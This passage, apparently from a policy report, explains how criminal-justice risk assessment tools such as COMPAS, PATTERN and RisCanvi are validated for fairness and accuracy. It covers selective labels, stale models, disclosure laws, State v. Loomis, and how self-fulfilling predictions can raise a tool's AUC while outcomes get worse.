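This gives a false positive rate of 60% for group A (1 × 0.67 × 0.9) and 14% for group B (0.43 × 0.67 × 0.5). If *v* and *c* are the same in two groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool makes no false positives or catches no reoffenders. A different *c* could cancel out the gap, but then the tool would miss a larger share of reoffenders in one group. That is impossible in this example because the reoffending rates are fixed at 60% for people rated high risk and 20% for people rated low risk, so each group's base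 rate determines what share of its members are rated high risk, and therefore *c*.

An agency could make the false positive rates equal by randomly selecting about 570 of the 750 high-risk people in group A and relabeling them as low risk, which would lower that group's rate to 14%. But then 48% of the people labeled low risk in group A would reoffend, compared with 20% in group B, so a judge could no longer read the low-risk label the same way for both groups.

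This does not excuse every gap in false positive rates. The PATTERN study found one that the difference in base rates only partly explains.

| | COMPAS, white | COMPAS, Black | PATTERN, white men | PATTERN, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 39% | 51% | 43% | 50% |
| Higher-risk people who reoffended | 59% | 63% | 72% | 66% |
| False positive rate | 23% | 45% | 19% | 41% |
| Reoffenders rated lower risk | 48% | 28% | 37% | 23% |

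PATTERN's higher-risk label was less accurate for Black men than for white men. According to the formula, the false positive rate for Black men would have been about 30% if the label had been equally accurate (72%) and had still flagged the same share of Black reoffenders. So roughly half the gap in false positive rates comes from the tool overestimating Black men's risk. At the same score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to reoffend, and this difference had grown since the previous study.

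The label matters to prisoners because those at lower risk can earn five more days of credit towards early transfer or release for every 30 days of programmes. The Justice Department moved the thresholds between risk levels in 2022, which reduced the racial impact. But moving the thresholds does not change the rates of reoffending at each score, which still differ between groups.

PATTERN also underestimates the risk of some groups relative to white men. On the scale for violent reoffending, Black men reoffended at a rate 4.9 percentage points higher than white men with the same score. The general scale underestimates the risk of Native American men. Among men it rated lower-risk, 53% of Native Americans reoffended, compared with 26% of white men. A single verdict of "biased" or "unbiased" would hide these differences, so a validation should report each group's base rate, false positive and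 false negative rates, and observed reoffending rate at each score.

The most important measure depends on the decision. A judge reading one score needs it to indicate the same level of risk for everyone. A public defender who wants to know how many people a jail holds needlessly will care more about false positives. The choice of measure is political and should not be left to the statistician who runs the study.

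### Small groups and uncertainty

Every rate in a validation is an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval, a range that reflects how much the result could vary by chance. In Yolo County, 12 of 136 low-risk people failed, a rate of 9% with a 95% interval of about 5% to 15%. Only 23 of the 136 were Black. If two of those 23 had failed, the rate would again be 9%, but the interval would be about 2% to 27%, too wide to show whether the tool was fair to Black defendants.

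The Judicial Council set minimum sample sizes to avoid this problem. It validated a tool only when it had more than 200 cases, and compared groups only when it had at least 1,000 cases in total and more than 200 in each group. Yolo County's study, with 120 Black people and 141 women, was too small to compare groups under that rule, but RDA Consulting reported the comparisons anyway.

The number of people rearrested matters as much as the number of people in the study. The PATTERN cohort included 5,157 women, but only 285 had a violent rearrest within three years. Their AUC of 0.745 has a confidence interval of 0.718 to 0.772, about five times as wide as the men's. Only one of the 96 Asian women had a violent rearrest, so their AUC of 0.716 means that she scored higher than about 72% of the others. The published interval, 0.618 to 0.813, is far too narrow, because we cannot tell from one case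 how the next woman to reoffend would have scored.

Small samples can also make a tool look fair. NAPSA, the US association of pretrial services agencies, lists 17 validations in *Pretrial Assessments* (2024). Four found racial bias or disparities for at least one outcome, twelve found none and one did not check. Finding none can mean that the groups had similar results or that the study had too few people to detect a difference, and readers need the confidence intervals to distinguish the two.

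Very large samples create the opposite risk, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The size of the difference then matters more than its statistical significance.

An agency with few cases can combine data from several years or counties, which gives more precise estimates but may hide local differences. When the Judicial Council looked at counties separately, it found racial differences in new arrests among people with the same PSA score in one large county but not in another. If the agency cannot combine data, it should report that it does not know whether the tool works for a group with too few cases.

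### People whom judges did not release

A pretrial validation study can count failures only among people whom judges released. This limitation is called the selective labels problem, and a larger sample does not solve it.

In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants with the highest risk score for missing court, the judge learns at the hearing that 40 have a stable home and a relative who will drive them to court, and releases only those 40. Twelve of them miss court, a rate of 30%. If half of the other 60 would have missed court if released, the true rate for the score is 42%. The validation study can count only the released defendants, so it puts the rate at 30%, and a developer who refits the tool to these data will make it underestimate the risk.

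This kind of selection can make high scores look less predictive than they are. In California, the rate of missed hearings fell slightly at the highest PSA score. This could be due to chance, or judges may have released only the most reliable people with that score.

Judges' release decisions can also distort comparisons between groups. If judges release high-scoring Black defendants only when they seem exceptionally safe, but are less strict with white defendants, the released Black defendants will be rearrested less often than released white defendants with the same score. The tool will then appear to overestimate Black defendants' risk. California's results fit this explanation as well as they fit a flaw in the PSA.

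A validator can at least show how much uncertainty the missing outcomes create. In Yolo County, 229 of the 729 people released failed, but the outcomes of the 893 who were not released are unknown. If judges had released everyone, the failure rate could have been anywhere from 14%, if none of the 893 had failed, to 69%, if all had. Publishing the release rate at each score for each group would show where outcomes are missing.

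Differences between judges can narrow the range. Where a court assigns cases at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The outcomes of defendants whom only the lenient judges would release then give some idea of what would have happened if the strict judges had released similar defendants. This works only for defendants whom at least some judges would release.

Selective labels are less of a problem for tools used in prisons, because most prisoners are eventually released. But the people released early are not a random sample, and those who stay longer are older when their follow-up begins.

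### Tools that go stale

A tool uses data from one period to make predictions about another. It becomes outdated if the relationship between its inputs and the outcome changes in between, even if nobody alters the tool.

In *Cohort Bias in Predictive Risk Assessments of Future Criminal Justice System Involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) used the records of Chicago children born in different years to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24. Models built on the older cohorts overestimated the chance of arrest for the younger ones. This held for every type of model they tried and for all racial groups. Arrest had become less common among young people with the same background, and the models could not account for this change.

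Reform can have the same effect. *Danger Ahead* (Koepke and Robinson, 2018) uses the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts based on data from before a change in bail practice. If a court starts sending text-message reminders, for example, fewer people miss hearings. A tool built on earlier cases will then overestimate the risk of missed hearings, and judges may detain people because of a risk that the court has already reduced.

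Catalonia's data show how fast conditions can change. Of the prisoners released between 2010 and 2014, 44% returned to prison on a new sentence within five years, compared with 29% of those released in 2019. When Singh and Castillo built new points tables from data on earlier releases, the average false positive rate was 26% on those data and 43% on the 2019 releases.

The Catalan study found this because it tested the models on people released after those in the training data. A validator who pooled all the years and tested on a random portion would have missed most of it. The AUC can also fail to show it, because it measures only how well the scores rank people. A simple precaution is to plot the observed rate at each score separately for each year.

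If only the rates have changed, the agency can keep the points and publish new rates for each score, then adjust the thresholds in its decision framework. If the ranking has become worse, the developer needs to refit the tool.

Recent data can be unrepresentative. Sonoma County's *Sonoma PSA Validation* (2023) covers July 2020 to January 2022, when the pandemic reduced the number of people in the programme and probably changed the mix of people in it. But waiting for a long follow-up means the data are old by the time the results are published. The PATTERN study of August 2024, which GAO still listed as the latest in January 2026, describes people released in 2018 and 2019.

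### When equally accurate models give different answers

A tool can pass all these tests and still give a person a score that depends on an arbitrary choice of model, because developers can often build many models that are equally accurate overall but score some people differently. Singh and Castillo tested how often this would happen with RisCanvi.

Singh and Castillo first needed better data, because Catalan officials label outcomes by hand and irregularly. They turned the legal rules for what counts as reoffending into a program, and specialists from the Catalan justice department corrected samples of its output until its labels matched theirs. The program then reproduced the official labels for all releases from 2010 to 2015. It labelled 17,542 releases, 17 times as many as RisCanvi's current training data contains.

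Singh and Castillo used the training portion of these data to build 78 points tables with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups of age, sex and nationality. For a random person and a random pair of tables, the two predictions matched 91% of the time, but all 78 tables agreed for only about 70% of people. For the other 30%, most of them close to the threshold, the prediction depended on which table the agency picked. Agreement could be lower elsewhere, because Singh and Castillo had already excluded tables with larger gaps between groups.

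One proposal is to score each person with all 78 tables and use the lowest result, so that a person counts as high risk only if every table rates them high risk. The argument is that a high score can deprive someone of their freedom, so doubt should count in the prisoner's favour, as it does in criminal law.

The table below compares this rule with three alternatives for the 1,881 people released in 2019. One is CatBoost, a more complex model that combines many decision trees. According to Singh and Castillo, the firm Dribia, in a 2024 audit for the Catalan government, recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost.

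| | Reoffenders missed | False positive rate | Largest gap in false positive rates between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi today | 84% | 5% | 7.5 points |
| CatBoost | 12% | 47% | 11.4 points |
| A single new points table | 17% | 43% | 2.5 points |
| Lowest score from 78 tables | 31% | 28% | 0.5 points |

The simple points tables did about as well as CatBoost, which weakens the case for a model that staff cannot check by hand. Taking the lowest score nearly removed the gap in false positive rates, but it missed 31% of reoffenders, compared with 17% for a single table.

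Despite its name, however, the lowest-score rule is much less lenient than RisCanvi is today. Of the roughly 1,340 people who did not reoffend, RisCanvi wrongly flagged about 70, and the new rule would have flagged about 370. Part of this difference may come from the tools' different thresholds. Singh and Castillo report no AUC, so their figures do not show how much better the new tables rank people.

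The rule also benefited somewhat from a gap in the training data. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the data included people who had reoffended but not those who hadn't, because the five years were not yet up. This raised the predictions, and taking the lowest score brought them back down. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this and point out that any agency using recent data would face the same problem. They found that the rule performed better than averaging the tables, picking one at random or taking the highest score. A further study could test whether one table with a higher threshold does just as well.

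Singh and Castillo also see the rule as a substitute for an appeal that few prisoners could make. To contest a score, a prisoner would have to show that an equally good model gives a lower score, but neither prisoners nor the staff who assess them can usually see how the score is calculated.

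## What to disclose, and to whom

A prisoner who wants to contest a RisCanvi score needs to see how staff arrived at it. A researcher looking for racial bias can work without the formula but needs the scores and later records of thousands of people. An agency could therefore disclose what one of them needs without disclosing anything useful to the other.

An agency can disclose that it uses a risk assessment tool. It can also disclose the tool's items, weights and validation studies; the calculation behind one person's score; or case-level data, which has one row for each person assessed.

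| What the agency discloses | What a reader can check | What the reader still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| That it uses the tool, and for which decisions | Whether a score may have played a part in a case | How the tool produces the score |
| Items, weights and validation studies | Whether the items are relevant and the tests sound | Whether staff scored a given person correctly |
| The calculation for one person | Errors in that person's record or in the arithmetic | Whether other people's scores contain the same error |
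| Case-level data | Error rates for any group, on any measure | Why a person got a particular score, unless the formula is also public |

Daniel Price, the fictional defendant who missed a hearing 14 months ago, would need to see how his own score was calculated. If the hearing was really 26 months ago and a clerk entered the wrong year, he should have received 2 points for missed court instead of 3. He could not find this error from the published points table, which does not show the answers staff entered for him.

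ProPublica did not have the formula for COMPAS. Its reporters found the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants by matching people's scores with their later arrests. If Florida had published the formula but withheld the scores, that analysis would have been much harder.

### Idaho's law on pretrial tools

Idaho was the first US state to pass a law specifically on the transparency of pretrial tools, according to *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) by EPIC, a privacy group that had campaigned for such rules. The law took effect on 1 July 2019.

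The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) lets anyone inspect, audit and test the documents and data that a developer used to build or validate a pretrial tool. The public may also see later records and written policies on how agencies use and validate the tool. If a court has considered a score, or an expert witness has relied on one, either side in the case may review all the data and calculations behind it. Developers and agencies may not cite trade secrecy or other intellectual property rights to keep the development and validation records out of discovery, the stage of a court case at which each side must hand over evidence.

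The law bars trade secrecy claims only in discovery, although EPIC describes it as preventing a trade secrecy defence. A journalist has a general right to inspect the same records, but cannot rely on that clause if the developer claims a trade secret. The right to see a calculation also arises only once a court has considered the score, which may be too late to change the bail decision.

The law also does not require anyone to validate a tool, so an agency with no validation study to show the public would still comply. It covers only decisions about bail and release conditions, so it does not help a prisoner whose parole board uses a secret tool.

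### California's rule for choosing a tool

California's SB 36 requires pretrial agencies to validate their risk assessment tools and to publish the validation studies, along with each tool's items, their weights and how staff score them. When selecting a tool, an agency must ensure that it can publish all of this.

That rule applies before the contract is signed, when the agency has the most bargaining power because a vendor that refuses to publish loses the sale. Once a county has trained its staff on a secret tool and connected it to local databases, switching is expensive and the vendor can refuse.

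SB 36 does not give defendants a right to see the calculations behind their own scores. A defence lawyer can recalculate a score from the published table only if they know which answers staff entered. California restricts access to case-level data more than Idaho does. Its Judicial Council may share the data only in anonymised form and only with researchers under contract.

An agency writing its own policy could combine the better parts of the two laws. It would publish the points table and validation studies, give the defence a completed scoring sheet before the hearing, and share anonymised cases with researchers under contract.

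### State v. Loomis

The best-known US ruling on a secret tool is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

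Northpointe treated the way COMPAS weighs its inputs as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check whether his sentence was based on accurate information, as the constitution requires. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed because Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could have corrected a wrong answer or argued that other facts made the score misleading.

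This reasoning covers the inputs but not the weights. If Loomis had proved that he had 11 earlier arrests instead of 12, nobody in the courtroom could have worked out whether his score would change. The two sides even disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis said sex was a risk factor in the score, while the state said COMPAS only compared each person with others of the same sex.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, which she called a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get". *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law review article on the ruling, argues that the court misapplied precedent and offered only warning labels.

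The court let judges consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to decide whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must give reasons for the sentence that don't depend on the score.

These limits are hard to reconcile with another part of the ruling, which lets judges use low scores to divert people from prison. If a defendant would have avoided prison with a score of 2 but is sent there with a score of 8, it is hard to argue that the score did not determine the outcome.

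Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must list the limits and should also give five warnings:

- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk people but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority defendants as higher risk.
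- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Agencies must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

### Whether the warnings inform a judge

None of the warnings includes a number. A judge who reads that some studies have raised questions about minority defendants does not learn how large the problem is or how to respond, such as whether to treat a Black defendant's score of 8 as a 7. In Broward County, the answer would depend on whether she compared false positive rates or rearrest rates among people with similar scores.

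The warning about group data applies to every risk assessment tool, so it gives a judge no reason to trust COMPAS less than any other. She learns from the warning about secrecy that information is missing, but not how to get it. The warning about the tool's purpose is more useful because she can act on it by using the score only to plan treatment and supervision.

Part of the warning about local evidence may have been out of date from the start. *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), a Wisconsin Department of Corrections notice to staff, took effect six months before the ruling. Norming sets a scale by comparing people with a reference group, so COMPAS may already have stopped comparing Wisconsin defendants with a national sample. But norming does not test predictions, so the lack of a local validation study was still a good reason for caution. The court said the warnings should change as new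 evidence arrives.

In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. They used fifty real cases, and the researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying who reoffended. Plainer wording made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were.

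The only participants who clearly followed the tool less were those who received strong graphical warnings, feedback on their decisions and rewards for being right. The effect was harmful, because they departed from the tool more in cases where it was closer to the truth. Judges have more training than these participants and might respond differently, but the Wisconsin court cited no evidence that its warnings would work.

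The judge who sentenced Loomis had not seen the warnings. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence anyway, partly because the judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2023) argues that this was the wrong comparison. To find out whether the score contributed to the sentence, the court should have asked what the judge would have done if the score had been different. A judge who sees a high score that confirms his view may sincerely believe he did not need it, even if a low score would have made him hesitate.

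A better notice would give the judge outcomes, such as how many of every 100 people in Wisconsin with the same score had a new conviction within two years, with a confidence interval and separate rates for groups large enough to measure. The experiment gives little reason to expect that this would change many decisions, but the defence could cite the figure in argument.

### Arguments for secrecy

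The commercial argument for secrecy is that it protects investment. A company may spend years collecting data and fitting a model, and it loses its advantage if competitors can copy the weights from a public website. Without secrecy, fewer companies might try to build better tools.

However, there are other ways to pay for development. A philanthropy funded the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and the federal government commissioned PATTERN, and both tools have public points tables. Vendors can also charge for software, training and support, which agencies need even when the formula is public. If a tool with a secret formula is already in use, a court can order the vendor to show the formula to a defence expert and forbid the expert to share it.

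Secrecy can also stop the agency from understanding its own tool. In *Flores v. Stanford* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2021), the plaintiffs alleged that New York's parole board relied on COMPAS without knowing whether it took account of the lesser culpability of juveniles. Without knowing this, the board cannot tell whether to adjust for youth separately, and it could count a prisoner's age at the time of the crime twice or not at all.

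When a tool is based on court records, disclosing its weights gives people little room to manipulate their scores. Nobody can change their age at first arrest, and a defendant who keeps his PSA score low by coming to every hearing has done what the court wanted. Manipulation is a stronger argument for secrecy when tools use interviews, because a prisoner could pretend to have dropped old friends or changed his attitudes. But he can usually guess the better answer without knowing its weight. Staff can check claims about work and housing, and an agency worried about manipulation could drop the questions that staff cannot verify.

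Privacy is a good reason to restrict case-level data, but not to hide a formula, which contains nobody's personal details. Removing names may not protect people's identities. In the PATTERN study, for example, someone who knew about the only Asian woman with a violent rearrest could find her row in the file and read the rest of her record. Idaho's law opens a developer's data to public inspection and contains no rule on anonymity. California's approach protects people better, although researchers depend on the Judicial Council to agree to a contract.

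### Whether secret tools predict better

Secrecy is harder to defend because the evidence suggests that secret tools do not predict much better than published ones. In her opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court case, Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

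Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported a similar result in the journal *Science Advances* in 2018, using a formula with only two inputs. Equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the study had only limited internal validation. This can lead to over-fitting, in which a model matches the data used to build it so closely that it looks more accurate than it will be on new cases. The company also argued that the result confirmed that COMPAS meets the accepted standard, an AUC of 0.70.

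The objection about over-fitting is reasonable, and an independent test on new cases could settle it. The argument about the AUC does not support secrecy, because if COMPAS and a simple formula both reach an AUC of 0.70, a court gains no accuracy by accepting the secret one.

Singh and Castillo's 2026 study of Catalan prisoners points to the same conclusion, since their simple points tables did about as well as the more complex CatBoost model. They tested complexity rather than secrecy, but a secret model would probably need extra complexity to outperform a simple public table.

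An agency can fairly compare a vendor's tool with a simple published scoring table by using both to score the same past cases. Comparing AUCs from different places cannot show which tool is better, because the people and outcomes differ. If the vendor's tool is not clearly more accurate on those cases, the agency has little reason to accept secrecy.

### California's public register

People cannot ask to see a calculation if they do not know that an agency scored them. A public register of the tools in use can help. A 2023 law requires California's technology department to report each year on "high-risk" automated decision systems, meaning those that assist or replace human judgement in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including those in criminal justice.

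The first report listed no such systems. The second, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), came out in June and listed six in use, three of them in the corrections department. They were not all new, since the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI*. The technology department attributed the increase to more thorough checks, which included meeting agencies and questioning them about their systems.

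Agencies still decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk. Of the 182 agencies the department surveyed, four reported a high-risk system. Six others reported one and then withdrew it with the department's agreement. None of the withdrawn systems concerned criminal justice, but a corrections agency could leave out a tool in the same way. The law also exempts the judicial branch, and the survey covers only state agencies, so the register does not cover the pretrial tools that local agencies use.

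The entries are most informative about how the corrections department uses a score. One covers the California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA), which uses age, sex and criminal record to predict a felony arrest within three years of release on parole. Prisoners with the highest score, 5, cannot join the department's community reentry programmes, and they receive "High Control" supervision on parole.

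The CSRA entry also explains how to appeal. The department cannot change an automated score, so the prisoner must appeal to the county that reported the criminal history. An appeal could remove someone else's conviction from the prisoner's record, but the prisoner cannot use it to dispute how much weight the tool gives to their own convictions.

The corrections entries give no AUC, false positive rates or results by race. For COMPAS, the corrections department reports only that it periodically commissions validation studies. It calls the CSRA a "second opinion" on COMPAS, but according to the Northpointe guide that the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited, COMPAS risk scores also depend largely on criminal history, so one mistake in a person's record could raise both scores. Each entry would be more useful with a link to the latest validation study and the number of overrides, which the department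 already tracks for one of its parole tools.

### What disclosure cannot show

The California Department of Technology's register shows how one score can affect several later decisions. Suppose a prisoner is released with a CSRA score of 5 and receives the strictest supervision. Her parole agent sees her often, so the agent is more likely to notice if she breaks a condition. When the agent records a violation, another tool combines her CSRA score with the seriousness of the violation to recommend a response. The CSRA score also counts towards the recommendation to end or continue her parole. Because supervision violations are among the CSRA's inputs, this violation could also raise her next score.

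Readers can infer from the register that this sequence is possible, but not how often it happens. Even the complete CSRA formula would not show how many people who scored 5 would have finished parole without a violation under lighter supervision.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that developers and users should explain how a tool interacts with the people and institutions around it, as well as how it calculates a score. They call this "explainability-in-context". To provide it, an agency would need to link each person's scores to the decisions that followed and to later scores and offences, over several years.

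## How an accurate prediction can help cause what it predicts

A risk score can change the outcome it predicts. If a judge imprisons a man because of a high score, and prison makes him more likely to reoffend, the tool has helped to cause the new offence. A validator who later compares scores with outcomes will count this self-fulfilling prediction as correct. An ordinary validation study cannot distinguish it from a prediction that was right for other reasons.

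### From a high score to a new offence

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen describe a fictional 18-year-old, Tyler, whom police arrest for possessing methamphetamine with intent to distribute it. He has no criminal record, but a tool rates him high risk, so the judge rules out probation and sentences him to five years in prison. A cellmate extorts money from him. For protection, Tyler joins a gang and promises to do jobs for it later. Within six months of his release, he kills a man in a robbery.

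In a validation study, Tyler would appear as a high-risk person who reoffended. He would not have met the cellmate if he had been on probation, but the study has no record of what he would have done in that case.

A prediction can fulfil itself in this way only if the score affects the sentence and the sentence affects later behaviour. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen use Tyler's story to show that this can happen, not how often it does. How much imprisonment affects later offending is uncertain, since research cited in *Compounding Injustice* (2020) found either no effect or a slight increase.

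Developers usually leave this effect out. *Compounding Injustice* criticises Pennsylvania's sentencing commission for treating reoffending as unaffected by the sentence. John Copas and Peter Marshall, who published a reconviction scale for probation officers in 1998, acknowledged that it did not account for any effect of the sentence. Equivant has written that this scale strongly influenced COMPAS. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen found no sign in the company's guide that COMPAS deals with the problem.

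*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* defines a prediction as self-fulfilling when someone finds it credible and acts on it, the action affects the person concerned, and the predicted event happens. This includes cases where the event would have happened anyway and the prediction changed only how it came about. Tyler might also have committed a robbery if he had been given probation. His record would look the same whether or not he would have, so the court could not tell from it whether prison was a mistake.

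King and Mertens point out that self-fulfilling predictions "prompt no error signals". But if a court gives a high-risk person effective help and he stays out of trouble, the prediction looks wrong. Zezulka and Genin argue in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that we should usually want high-risk predictions to look wrong in this way.

### Traits that predict because of past sentences

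The same mechanism can distort the data developers use to build a tool. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen imagine that courts happened to imprison people with blue hair unusually often, although hair colour has nothing to do with crime. Suppose everyone has a 30% chance of reoffending after probation and a 40% chance after prison. If judges imprisoned 80% of people with blue hair and 20% of everyone else, 38% of people with blue hair would reoffend, compared with 32% of the others.

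A developer would find that blue hair predicts reoffending, and a validator using data from the same courts would confirm it. If the tool then gave people with blue hair higher scores, judges would have a new reason to imprison them, which would keep the correlation going.

In this example, comparing people who received the same sentence shows the problem. Whatever their hair colour, the reoffending rate is 40% among prisoners and 30% among people on probation. Real data are harder to interpret, because judges choose sentences for reasons that also predict reoffending, and some of those reasons are not recorded. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen accept that such comparisons are a crude way to identify causes.

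### An AUC that rises as outcomes get worse

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues worked out mathematically when a model can do harm and still look accurate. They write about medicine, where doctors use a model's prediction of an outcome such as survival to decide whom to treat. The same mathematics can describe a court that uses a tool to decide whom to detain.

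Suppose a tool rates 1,000 people as high risk and 1,000 as low risk. The court releases everyone, and 40% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group reoffend. The court then starts to detain the high-risk group for a time, which raises that group's reoffending rate after release to 50%. The last column of the table shows the outcome if the court had instead sent the high-risk group to a programme that cut the rate to 30%.

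| | Everyone released | High-risk group detained | High-risk group in a helpful programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk people who reoffend | 400 | 500 | 300 |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| All reoffenders | 600 | 700 | 500 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 67% | 71% | 60% |
| Non-reoffenders rated low risk | 57% | 62% | 53% |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

When a tool has only two levels, the AUC is the average of the share of reoffenders rated high risk and the share of non-reoffenders rated low risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) derive this in their preprint. For the court that releases everyone, these shares are 67% and 57%, so the AUC is 0.62.

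Detention causes 100 more people to reoffend, yet the AUC rises to 0.66 and the false positive rate falls from 43% to 38%, because 100 people who would have been false positives now count as correct predictions. The tool's rating on the Judicial Council's scale improves from "fair" to "good". The helpful programme prevents 100 people from reoffending, but the AUC falls to 0.57, so an agency that judged the change by the AUC might abandon a programme that worked.

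These figures count only offences after release. A full assessment would also count the offences that detention prevented while people were locked up and the harm it did to them.

### When a rising AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people use it to make decisions. They call it harmful to a group if that group's expected outcome is worse under the new policy than under the old one. A self-fulfilling model is therefore not necessarily harmful. For example, a model that changes nothing counts as self-fulfilling because its AUC stays the same.

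The proof covers a simple case in which each person either receives a treatment or does not, and the predicted event either happens or does not. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, which divides people into two groups. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the event is above a threshold. The share of people in each group stays the same.

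In this case the treatment changes for only one group. The model is self-fulfilling if treatment makes the predicted event more likely in both groups, and its AUC falls if treatment makes the event less likely in both. The model is harmful if it leads doctors to add a treatment that makes a group worse off, or to withdraw one that was helping. This is true however accurate the model was on past cases, so a high AUC before use does not rule out harm.

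Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then withdraws treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the worst outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and raises the model's AUC.

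The table applies the result to courts and hospitals. For the courts, "treatment" means detention.

| Change in policy | Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court starts to detain high-risk people | No one | People likely to reoffend | Harm | Benefit |
| A court stops detaining low-risk people | Everyone | People likely to reoffend | Benefit | Harm |
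| A hospital stops treating patients with a poor outlook | Everyone | Patients likely to survive | Harm | Benefit |
| A hospital starts to treat patients with a good outlook | No one | Patients likely to survive | Benefit | Harm |

The AUC rises when the gap between the groups' outcomes widens. Whether this is good depends on which group's outcomes changed, and a validation study does not show that unless the validator knows the previous policy.

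For example, suppose another court used to detain everyone, and 50% of its high-risk people and 25% of its low-risk people reoffended. It adopts the same tool and releases the low-risk group, whose reoffending rate falls to 20%. The AUC rises from 0.63 to 0.66. The two courts now have the same policy, reoffending rates and AUC, but adopting the tool led to 50 fewer people reoffending in this court and 100 more in the one that used to release everyone.

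Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations to check whether harmful self-fulfilling models arise only in extreme conditions. Such models appeared even when treatment effects were moderate, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

### How far the result applies to courts

Few courts meet the assumption of a uniform earlier policy, because judges without a tool already release some people and detain others, partly based on the same facts a tool would use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such mixed policies to future work. The closest match in criminal justice would be a measure that nobody received before, such as a new form of electronic monitoring that a county introduces together with its tool.

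Most tools also have more than two levels, and then the table can be wrong. Suppose a tool has three levels with 1,000 people in each, and the groups reoffend at rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. The court already detains the top group. Because of the tool, the court now detains the middle group too, and that group's rate rises to 50%. There are again 100 more reoffenders, but this time the AUC falls from 0.685 to 0.681.

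Judges do not always follow a tool, which weakens the effect but does not reverse it. If the judges in the two-level example had detained a random half of the high-risk group, that group's rate would have risen to 45% and the AUC to 0.64. In a small county's validation study, a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

The result fits prison sentences better than pretrial detention. A pretrial study would have no outcomes for a high-risk group that the court detained until trial, which is the selective labels problem. Any harm from detention would appear later, in new cases and new scores. A study of a sentencing or prison tool can follow people after their release, including those the decision harmed.

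Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using their table to judge a model that an organisation has already put into use without a proper trial. They do not recommend it as a routine test. Their more useful finding for a court is that a good AUC, whether measured before or after a tool comes into use, is not evidence that the tool improves outcomes.

### How refitting hides the harm

Checking calibration can reveal a change that does not show up in the AUC. If the tool predicted that 40% of the high-risk group would reoffend and 50% now do, a validator will see the difference.

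But a validator who finds more rearrests than the tool predicted will not see the cause. Detention may have made people more likely to reoffend, or police may have started to make more arrests. In both cases the tool appears to underestimate risk, so a judge may conclude that these people are more dangerous than the court thought and detain them for longer, which is the wrong response if detention caused the increase.

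The usual remedy is to refit the tool to recent data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) write in *Performative Prediction* that, in machine learning, a model's influence on outcomes often appears as "distribution shift", a change in the data after the developer built the model. A developer who assumes the shift has an outside cause will update the tool so that it predicts 50% for the high-risk group. The next validation will show a 50% reoffending rate in that group and an AUC that is still 0.66, and the earlier rate of 40% will appear only in the old records.

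An agency can hide harm in the same way if it keeps the points but publishes new rates for each score. Updating the rates is sound when arrest rates have changed for reasons unrelated to the tool, as they did for the younger generations of Chicago children. An agency therefore needs to check whether its own decisions could have changed the rates before it updates them.

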